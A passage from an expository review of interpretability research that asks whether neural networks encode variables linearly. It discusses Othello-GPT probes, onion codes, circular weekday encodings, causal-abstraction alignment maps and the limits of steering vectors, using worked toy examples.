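| Linear; black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer; black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

They could also edit the board without gradient descent, by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from the nonlinear method. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's own past moves, and others only to the opponent's, which fits the same interpretation. Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found a linear encoding of opposing pieces that affects the network's choice of move.

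Nanda recounts that, before the result was known, Chris Olah of Anthropic predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing something from a linear encoding, while Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original experiments, thought the encoding itself was nonlinear. Olah was right, and because he made his prediction beforehand, the result is better evidence for linear encoding than an explanation found afterwards would have been.

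### What the Othello case supports

The failed linear probe wrongly suggested that Othello-GPT does not keep track of the board, while the nonlinear probe correctly suggested that it does. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell writes that the nonlinear result did not impress her but the later linear one persuaded her, especially after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove it. The comparison with an untrained network had already addressed much of her worry about powerful probes.

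Mitchell still doubts that the network has a compact model of the game. The essay describes later work in which student researchers found neurons that follow narrow local rules. One rule is that if someone has just played a4, and b4 and c4 are occupied, then b4, c4 and d4 become "yours". The students conjecture that the network works out the board by adding up many such rules, some of which conflict. A linear probe would be just as accurate whether the board came from this collection of rules or from a compact algorithm.

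The network seems to combine the board with some shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board did. But editing the board still worked late in the game, where it cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

The linear probe's result was correct as a test of what the network has made explicit. Othello-GPT's activations make explicit whether a disc is "mine" or "theirs", but leave implicit whether it is black or white. The probe's failure to read disc colour therefore does not show that the network has no linear encoding of the board.

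### Changing the target

Linear readability may be weak evidence if researchers can change the target whenever a probe fails. Relabeling the discs as "mine" and "theirs" builds the parity computation into the labels, so the probe no longer has to do it. In the two-bit example, a linear probe can't read y = ab from the vector (a, b), but multiplying each label by b gives yb = a, which the probe reads perfectly. By that standard, (a, b) would encode parity linearly "relative to b", even though it is only a copy of the input.

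The Othello relabelling is more credible because the new target can't simply be read off the input. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe on the untrained network reached at most 37%. Even the 73% that Li and colleagues got for absolute colours on their untrained network is far below 99.6%. The relabelling is also a single rule for all 64 squares, follows from the symmetry of the game, and led to further predictions about attention heads and edits that proved correct. A relabelling chosen from hundreds of candidates because it scored best would have none of these advantages.

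Sometimes there is no fact about which variable is the natural one to probe for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. We could describe this as a nonlinear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of squared distance. The second description may suit the network better because Newton's law uses the square.

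In practice, a linear probe can recover a distance from its square almost as well as from the distance itself. For whole-number distances from 1 to 10, a linear regression on the square explains 95% of the variance in the distance. By contrast, a linear regression on two bits coded as ±1 explains none of the variance in their product. Nonlinear relationships therefore range from those a linear probe can read almost as well as a linear one to those it can't read at all.

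### The 2025 re-examination

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid trained probes because, they argue, probes can exploit spurious correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of synthetic games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to about 3–6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

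Yuan and Søgaard then ran pairs of models on the same games and looked for a linear map from one model's final activations to the other's. When they mapped GPT-2's activations onto those of BART, another language model, the average cosine similarity on synthetic games was 0.93, where 1 means identical directions. It was 0.91 when they learned the map without matched pairs of games. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probing results.

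The similarity is striking, but it is probably no better than a probe's result as evidence that the models represent the board. The comparison uses the final layer, from which each model computes its next move with a linear map. Models that have learned the same legal moves should have similar activations there, whatever they did in earlier layers. The method also still depends on linearity, because it matches the models' activations with a linear map. If one model encoded "mine" and "theirs" and another encoded "black" and "white", no linear map could match the two, even though both would represent the complete board.

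### Strong and weak hypotheses

Researchers often cite the Othello result in support of the linear representation hypothesis, a name they use for more than one claim. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a strong form, in which every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction in its activations, from a weak form, in which some features do.

A single counterexample would refute the strong form. The weak form is almost certainly true, since disc ownership in Othello is one example, but it predicts very little. Lee and colleagues point out that a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not among the "some" cases the weak form covers.

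To interpret a failed probe, a researcher needs to know how often networks linearly store the variables they use, as the researcher happened to define them. Neither form quite provides this, and nobody has measured it. Lee and colleagues describe evidence that a linear map can often take a language model from its activations for a country to those for its capital. The same approach fails for companies and their chief executives, although earlier work found that the models did well on both kinds of fact. Linear maps seem to work when the two names often occur together in the training text.

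Lee and colleagues propose that every claim about linear representation should specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data. For Othello-GPT, a claim of linear representation is then true for "mine" and "theirs" and false for "black" and "white", and nobody can defend the false claim by changing the feature afterwards. However, each result covers only the combination it specifies, so a researcher whose probe fails has to decide how much to infer from similar cases.

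### Onion codes

The clearest counterexample to the strong form comes from much smaller networks. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) examines gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single activation vector that they update at every step. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. During the repetition, each token a network produced became its next input.

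Networks with 512 or more units used a separate subspace, or set of directions, for each position in the sequence. Networks with 48 or 64 units used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred and marked its position by the size of its contribution. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion code because the network reads the sequence by peeling off one layer at a time.

As a made-up example, a single number can encode a sequence of three tokens. Let token A count as +1 and token B as −1, and multiply the first token by 1, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.16. The sequence A, B, A becomes 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76, which is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, which is negative, so the second token is B. Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, which is positive, so the third is A. This always works because the later tokens together can never outweigh the current one.

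| Sequence | Number | Sequence | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1.56 | BAA | −0.44 |
| AAB | 1.24 | BAB | −0.76 |
| ABA | 0.76 | BBA | −1.24 |
| ABB | 0.44 | BBB | −1.56 |

One number therefore stores the whole sequence, but a linear probe with a single threshold can reliably recover only the first token. A threshold at zero gives that token every time. The best threshold for the second token is right for six of the eight sequences, and the best for the third is right for only five. The probe fails on these two tokens even though the number is a weighted sum, and therefore a linear function, of all three.

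Csordás and colleagues tested this account with edits and probes. In one kind of edit, they searched for a separate subspace for each position, replaced its contents with those from another sequence and checked whether the output changed to match. They did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. In the onion edit, they learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position, then subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, both scaled for that position.

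| Units | Edit by position | Edit by pair | Onion edit | Linear probe | Hidden-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% | 1% | 4% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% | 31% | 55% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% | 89% | 98% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 100% |

The network with 64 units repeated 97% of sequences correctly, so it must have used the information that the linear probe missed. An ordinary nonlinear probe also failed, but a probe that imitated the network's own way of reading, by removing one token at a time, scored 97%. Adding a hidden layer to a probe therefore doesn't guarantee that it will find what a network uses.

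That way of reading is itself partly linear. The network chooses each output token with a linear map followed by a softmax, so the token it is about to produce must be linearly readable from its activations at that step. The linear probe failed because it had to read every token at once from the vector at the end of the input. A probe trained to read "the next token to repeat" from the vector at each step should succeed about as often as the network does. As in Othello, the variable would then meet the linear criterion because the target had changed, but here the probe would also have to read each token after the network had done the peeling.

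Small networks probably learn onion codes because nearly 300 combinations of token and position are hard to keep apart in 64 dimensions, whereas an onion code needs only 30 directions. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size without feeding the output back, the networks could no longer peel, and linear probes scored 89%.

It isn't clear how much this matters for language models. An onion code suits a task that needs its items in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for one in transformers. They suggest that large models may face similar pressure because they have far more features than dimensions. The onion edit also worked 94% of the time on 1,024-unit networks that had separate subspaces for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code.

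### Weekdays on a circle

Some encodings that researchers call nonlinear are easy for a linear probe to read. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and the months in another. They found the circles with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation vector using a few directions from a large learned set. Groups of similar directions spanned the planes that contain the circles.

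They define a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for instance, might be two independent features. The two coordinates of a weekday on a circle can't be split this way, because knowing one narrows down the other and both are usually active at once.

Suppose that the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 51.4° apart. The projection of each day onto Monday's direction is the cosine of the angle between them:

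| Day | Projection onto Monday's direction |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

A threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from every other day, and by symmetry the same threshold works for each other day along its own direction. A linear probe with one weighted sum per day can therefore identify all seven. Multiplying the projections by 10 before the softmax gives the right day a probability of 96%, and multiplying them by 20 raises it to 99.9%.

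No single direction represents the days as well as the whole circle does. Along the direction pointing to Monday, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value. Tilting the direction by about 13° towards Tuesday gives each day a different value, but the days then come in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, and the smallest gap between them is 0.19, compared with 0.87 between neighbours on the circle. The plane also makes some calculations simple. For example, one matrix can add two days to any starting day by rotating it 103°.

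It helps to keep three descriptions apart:

| Encoding | Example | Result for a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Whether an Othello disc is mine or theirs | One weighted sum reads the variable |
| A linear subspace | The day of the week on a circle | Several weighted sums read it together |
| Not linearly readable | Whether the disc is black or white; later tokens in an onion code | No set of weights reads it reliably |

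Engels and colleagues make the same distinction. They agree that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and dispute only the claim that one dimension is enough to represent them.

Even so, the circle does not make every fact about the day linearly readable. A straight line across the plane can separate a run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the rest, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. By Cover's formula, a line can produce 44 of the 128 ways of dividing seven such points into two labelled groups. A real activation vector has many more dimensions, though, and the model may well store the other facts there.

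In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah argues that the important claims of the linear representation hypothesis are that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes only its intensity. The number of dimensions is not essential. If a network represents weekdays on a circle, each day lies on a ray from the centre, and a longer vector along that ray means the day is more strongly present. Onion codes break the scaling rule, because a larger vector for the same token means an earlier position. Olah considers adding a requirement that features be almost linearly readable, but isn't sure how to state it or whether it belongs in the definition.

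### Curves, or separate points?

Researchers have since reported many other curved encodings. Lee and colleagues list spirals for numbers in several language models and for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. Most of these curves are no obstacle to a linear probe in principle. As an illustration, a spiral might store a number n as

(n/10, cos 36n°, sin 36n°).

A linear probe can read the number's size from the first entry, and its last digit from the other two in the same way it reads a weekday.

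Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, cite evidence that correlations in training data can produce circular arrangements of activations, and that a model can have such a circle without using it to calculate. Engels and colleagues found that moving activations along the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B during calendar arithmetic changed the answers accordingly, but the possibility of unused circles limits how far we can generalise from this result.

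Gupta and colleagues asked whether the parts of the circle between the days mean anything, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Engels and colleagues had found that an early hour shifts a day's position towards the day before and a late hour shifts it towards the day after, as if the circle encoded continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but the largest was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days about as much.

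They then moved the activations halfway towards the next day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane, which they had derived from early and late times, moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore keeps the time of day almost entirely separate from the weekday circle.

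Uncertainty between two days didn't put many activations between the days' directions either. As a sentence became less definite ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the activations mostly stayed near the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre. At an even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than in fully definite sentences. Olah's account of rays would predict roughly this, with distance from the centre representing the strength of the day.

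Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they steered around the circle at a constant speed. At layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smooth, which may explain why earlier work that steered at a late layer found a continuous curve. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

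If that is right, a linear probe with one direction per day describes the weekday encoding better than a continuous curve does. The uneven spacing makes little difference. If all the days were equally far from the centre, a neighbouring day 44° away would have a projection of 0.72, compared with 0.62 for even spacing, so a threshold could still separate the two days. But weekdays are an easy case because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous variables, such as colour, to future work.

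## Interventions and the choice of map

Researchers settled much of the argument about Othello-GPT and the weekday circle by changing activations and checking whether the output changed to match. Many of them think this kind of evidence makes rules about probes unnecessary, because if changing an encoding has the right effect, it hardly matters whether a linear probe could read it. But to change a variable, researchers first have to decide which part of the activations holds it, and that decision usually rests on an assumption about linearity.

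### Use as the test of a representation

Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence that neuroscientists give for representations into four kinds, three of them statistical. For a target variable s, a neural response r and some other feature n, they define

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance to n = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s).

Sensitivity is high when the response determines the target. Specificity is high when little besides the target affects the response, and invariance is high when n makes no further difference once the target is fixed.

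In the two-bit example, where y = ab, these measures have the same values for R1 = (a, b) and R2 = (a, b, ab). Each vector has the full bit of information about y, so its sensitivity is 1. Each has 2 bits of entropy, so its specificity is 0.5. Once y is fixed, a determines everything else in either vector, so the invariance to a is zero.

The fourth kind of evidence concerns functionality, meaning that the brain uses the information. Pohl and colleagues imagine a person who looks at an apple, judges how ripe it is and decides whether to eat it. Activity from the brain area that represents ripeness might spill over into a neighbouring area. The neighbouring area's activity would then carry information about ripeness and even predict the decision without affecting it. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the activity directly. In a well-known experiment, researchers stimulated neurons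 that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and the animals' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction.

Pohl and colleagues don't rank functionality above the other three. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, come closer to making it a requirement. They distinguish between information that researchers could decode and information that later computation uses, and ask researchers to link the two before claiming to have found a mechanism. One of their examples is human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorise the object.

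There is a strong case for saying that a network represents a variable only if it uses that variable. We say that a network represents the board to explain the moves it makes, and a variable that nothing reads can't explain any of them. Requiring use also makes sense of the idea that a representation can be wrong. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part has information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the part could misrepresent the property. For example, if the part of a network that registers whether two faces have the same expression registers "different" for two smiling faces, and the network then answers wrongly, the error in that part explains the wrong answer. If nothing read that part, its error would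 have no effect on the answer.

Su and Zhang (2026) formalize the distinction in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*. By their definition, a classifier uses a variable M if setting M to different values changes the distribution of its outputs. They prove that a variable can be decodable without being used, using a case like the earlier one, in which later layers give the third number of R2 a weight of zero.

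Their definition concerns the classifier as a whole, so it doesn't show which encoding the classifier relies on. A network that holds R2 might recompute ab from the first two numbers instead of using the third. Its output would still respond to a change in y in the input, so it would count as using y even though it never uses the explicit copy. To find out whether a network uses a particular encoding, a researcher has to change that encoding.

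### Deleting a variable

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, an intervention that removes a property such as part of speech from a language model's activations and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property, erased the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until linear probes could no longer find the property. Their main result, as Hu and colleagues summarise it, was that a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show how much a property matters to the model's behaviour.

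One round of erasing may not be enough to remove a feature. In the two-number stream from the argument about matrix multiplication, h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂, with d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the weights (1, −0.75) read x₁. Erasing the direction of those weights leaves a single number, 0.6x₁ + x₂, which still depends on x₁, so a second probe would detect x₁. Erasing the remaining direction removes x₁ completely, but it also removes x₂. If the model then performs worse, the loss of either feature could be responsible. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared the damage with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

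The method can also delete too little, because it removes only what linear probes can find. Deleting the third number of R2 leaves (a, b, 0). Linear probes can no longer find y, but an MLP can still compute it from a and b, so the output might not change. That result would show that the network can do without the explicit copy of y, but not that it can do without y.

Even a complete deletion can have a misleadingly small effect if the rest of the system compensates. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that after researchers switch off an attention head, later components partly compensate. Later layers of Othello-GPT similarly tended to undo edits to the model's internal representation of the board. An intervention can also have a misleadingly large effect. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region.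 The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other circuits that can function without the region.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

In a more demanding test, a researcher replaces a variable's value and predicts exactly how the output should change, which requires a proposed algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network's activations so that changing a variable and making the corresponding change to the activations always have corresponding effects.

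Suppose a network receives three bits, a, b and c, each +1 or −1, and outputs their product. The proposed algorithm first computes y = ab and then outputs yc. The network's middle layer holds two numbers,

u = (y + c)/√2 and v = (y − c)/√2,

and its later layers output the sign of |u| − |v|, which is always the sign of yc.

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces the part that supposedly holds y with its value from a second, source input. The researcher makes the same replacement in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. If the base input has y = +1 and c = +1, and the source has y = −1 and c = −1, the results are:

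| Run | (u, v) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Network on the base input | (1.41, 0) | +1 |
| Network on the source input | (−1.41, 0) | +1 |
| Algorithm on the base input, with y from the source | | −1 |
| Network on the base input, with u from the source | (−1.41, 0) | +1, no match |
| Network on the base input, with (u + v)/√2 from the source | (0, −1.41) | −1, match |

Replacing u fails because u mixes y with c. The researcher has to convert (u, v) into ((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2), which equals (y, c), replace the first number, and convert back. This conversion is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations so that different parts correspond to different variables. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's, and with this map it is 100%.

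For a real network, researchers usually find the map by gradient descent, adjusting it until the outputs match on a training set of interventions. They then measure its accuracy on other interventions. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier experiments with a network that, given two pairs of objects, had learned to detect when both pairs match or neither does. Researchers could not align the expected algorithm with groups of individual neurons, but they could align it after rotating the activations.

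The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and a nonlinear one can mislead. Suppose another network's middle layer holds (a, b, c), and its later layers multiply b by c and then multiply the result by a. This network never computes ab. The map that multiplies the first number by the sign of the second is invertible and turns (a, b, c) into (ab, b, c). Replacing the first number with a source value y′ and converting back gives (y′b, b, c). The later layers compute bc and multiply it by y′b, which gives y′c, as the algorithm predicts. The accuracy is 100% because the map computes ab before the replacement.

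In this example, a linearity condition prevents the mistake if y may occupy only one number, because no rotation of (a, b, c) can then pass all these tests. The condition doesn't help if y may occupy two numbers, since replacing a and b together also replaces their product.

### The theorem about unrestricted maps

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if an alignment map can be any invertible function at each layer, then under five assumptions a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that computes the same outputs. The theorem covers interchange interventions, including chains of them, in which every replacement value comes from an actual run.

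| Assumption | Its role in the proof |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are | Leaves plenty of activation vectors that no input produces |
| Different inputs give different activations at every layer | Keeps all the information the algorithm could need |
| At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output | Lets the map produce any answer the algorithm requires |
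| The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's variables, with a unit to spare in each layer | Gives each variable its own place |
| The network solves the task | Makes the outputs agree when nobody intervenes |

The proof builds a map that acts as a lookup table. The map re-expresses the activations for each input so that any one entry is enough to identify that input. This is possible because there are countably many inputs and uncountably many real numbers. Whichever entry the researcher assigns to y therefore determines y.

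Now suppose the researcher takes the entry for y from input 17 and leaves the other entries as they were for input 42. No input produces this mixture, so the map can convert it back into any unused activation vector. If the algorithm outputs, say, −1 when given y from input 17 and everything else from input 42, the map converts the mixture into a vector that makes the later layers output −1. Such a vector exists by the third assumption. Because networks are continuous functions, a region around that vector gives the same output, so there are enough vectors for each mixture to have its own, which keeps the map invertible.

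The network contributes very little to this success, because the map contains the algorithm's answer for every possible replacement and the later layers only output it.

The same difficulty arises with ideal probes, whose success shows nothing about the network. An unrestricted map decides what the network's later layers receive, so it can carry out the algorithm's computation before they start. Interventions had seemed to avoid this difficulty because the network's own layers produce the output. Sutter and colleagues present their result as a revival of the debate about probes, and Tiago Pimentel worked on both this theorem and the earlier one about probes.

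### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that it can be found with limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of increasing complexity. The simplest used individual neurons, the next used linear maps that preserve lengths and angles, and the most complex used reversible neural networks, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs.

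In one task, networks compared two pairs of objects, each object a list of four numbers. The networks had three layers of 16 units and were more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, the accuracy of interchange interventions fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the network no longer kept the comparisons in an accessible form there. When the maps were reversible networks, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so where a variable appeared to be located depended on the choice of map.

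They then repeated the test on networks with random weights, which can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's last assumption. With the most complex maps, the best of five runs was over 80% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. Simpler maps reached high accuracy only as training progressed.

The second task used Pythia, a family of small language models. Each prompt introduces two people and stops just before naming the person to whom one of them gave something. The model should continue with the other person's name. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, with 100% accuracy. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest models after training, even though those models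 never learn the task.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer reversible network was almost perfectly accurate from the start. One- and two-layer reversible networks became perfect later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. This suggests that training gradually moved the variable into a simpler form, much as linear probes become more accurate as a network learns. Sutter and colleagues feel drawn to linear maps for this reason, but say they can't justify this preference formally. They also note that linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even these maps may learn part of the task.

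Maps that exist in theory can still be hard to find. For the comparison of pairs, one candidate algorithm stored the first object and did everything else in a single later step. Accuracy for this algorithm stayed around 50% with every kind of map, even though the activations seemed to identify the first object. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to maps that were not powerful enough. In practice, even their most complex maps could not match a network to every algorithm.

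### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another form, but if any map is allowed, a perfect score is uninformative. They recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding and otherwise balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

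Geiger and colleagues define implementation so that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. They think the right class depends on what the explanation is for, and that generalisation and prediction are the best guides to choosing it. In 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. That is some support for linear maps, but they acknowledge that most of the research assumes linearity from the start, and researchers who search only with linear maps will find only linear encodings.

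Another proposal is to test the map on inputs that differ more from its training data. In the main experiments with Pythia, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names, the results for the largest model changed:

| Names in the test sentences | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Some also used in training the map | Nonlinear map perfect | Nonlinear map perfect |
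| All new | No alignment found | Nonlinear map perfect, linear map fairly accurate |

The map for the untrained model evidently depended on particular names, as one would expect of something close to a lookup table, while the trained model had a map that worked for any name. This difference is probably the best practical reply to the theorem so far, because it distinguishes the two models without requiring the map to be linear.

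Testing a map on unseen inputs doesn't rule out every bad map. The map that multiplies a by the sign of b follows a rule rather than memorising examples, so it works on all inputs and would pass any such test. It would still wrongly suggest that the network computes ab. Testing Othello probes on held-out games has the same limitation.

Some researchers have applied control tasks, another remedy from probing, to alignment methods. Sutter and colleagues suggest that probing's measures of description length or of the trade-off between accuracy and complexity could also be adapted. These measures would penalise a lookup table heavily and a single multiplication much less, though the size of the difference would depend on the measure.

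Linear maps can go wrong too. Critics have pointed out that changing a direction may affect the output through a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. As an invented example, suppose a network's activations include three numbers:

- p equals y, but no later part of the network reads it.
- q is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but later layers would respond to it.
- t also equals y, and the network uses it to produce its output, the sign of t + 2q.

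A researcher could intervene along the direction that gives p and q equal weight. On a base input with y = +1, (p, q) is (1, 0), and on a source input with y = −1 it is (−1, 0). Replacing the base input's component along this direction with the source's changes (p, q) to (0, −1). The output becomes the sign of 1 − 2, which is −1, as it would if y had changed. The reverse case also succeeds, so the test's accuracy is 100%. Yet the direction combines p, an encoding of y that doesn't affect the output, with q, which doesn't normally vary, and the test fails to identify t.

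*Parasite Features* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which an alignment map links causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. It gives conditions under which linear maps can do this, and shows experimentally that some do. More flexible maps raise the risk, so restricting researchers to linear maps would reduce false matches but not eliminate them. In one test, a more flexible map found a pathway by which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding an imitation doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, because the model may still store it in another form, possibly a nonlinear one. The paper therefore recommends harder tests, along with more flexible maps when simple ones fail.

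### Steering without decoding

If an intervention worked only where a network had already encoded the relevant information, success would at least show that the information was there. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested this with function vectors. A function vector is a model's average activations on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, minus its average activations on plain prompts. Adding this vector to the residual stream often makes the model do the task without any examples.

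The study covered 12 tasks in each of six models, or 72 combinations. A combination counted as steerable if adding the vector gave more than 10% accuracy on average. It counted as decodable if, at the best layer, the logit lens ranked the right token among the top ten for more than 10% of the examples. The logit lens was applied to activations from runs without steering.

| | Steerable | Not steerable |
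|---|---|---|
| Decodable with the logit lens | 58 | 3 |
| Not decodable with the logit lens | 10 | 1 |

The study found more combinations that were steerable but not decodable than combinations that were decodable but not steerable, contrary to the initial expectation that the second kind would be common. For example, in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector for capitals at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, while the logit lens found the right capital for at most 5.6% of countries.

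Two stronger decoders reduced the number of unexplained cases:

| Decoder | Steerable combinations it started from | Decoded | Still not decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The two rows start from different counts, so they aren't directly comparable. For the hidden-layer probe, "decoded" also meant beating a control probe trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. The hidden-layer probe's clearest success was in identifying a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The right letter was among its ten best guesses 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens.

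These results are weaker evidence against linear readability than the title suggests. This version of the tuned lens could only rescale and shift each number separately, so unlike an ordinary linear probe, it couldn't find a direction that combined several numbers. Three of the five combinations on which the hidden-layer probe failed involved object colours. Control probes did at least as well as the real ones on that task, so the test could hardly have detected real information there.

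The scoring may also explain part of the gap. A steered answer about capitals counted as right if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens output was checked for only one particular token. At the last layer the lens gives the model's own output, so if the steered model usually began its answer with the capital, the capital should usually have shown up there. In the base Llama model it showed up in the lens output at most 7.8% of the time, even after steering, so the model may often have begun its answer with some other token.

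The study still gives good reason not to treat successful steering as proof that an answer was already encoded. The vectors worked best at early layers, often between layers 2 and 8, while answers typically became readable only around layers 28 to 32. Reading the vectors through the unembedding gave mostly unrelated tokens, even when they steered with over 90% accuracy. The vectors seem to work as instructions for a task that the later layers then carry out.

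Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component affects behaviour from showing what it does. Function vectors with similar effects on behaviour can have quite different effects inside the model. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the share of object colours readable with the logit lens from 1% to 92%. In the Llama and Gemma models, steering on the tasks that the lens couldn't decode was about as successful but left the lens's readings almost unchanged.
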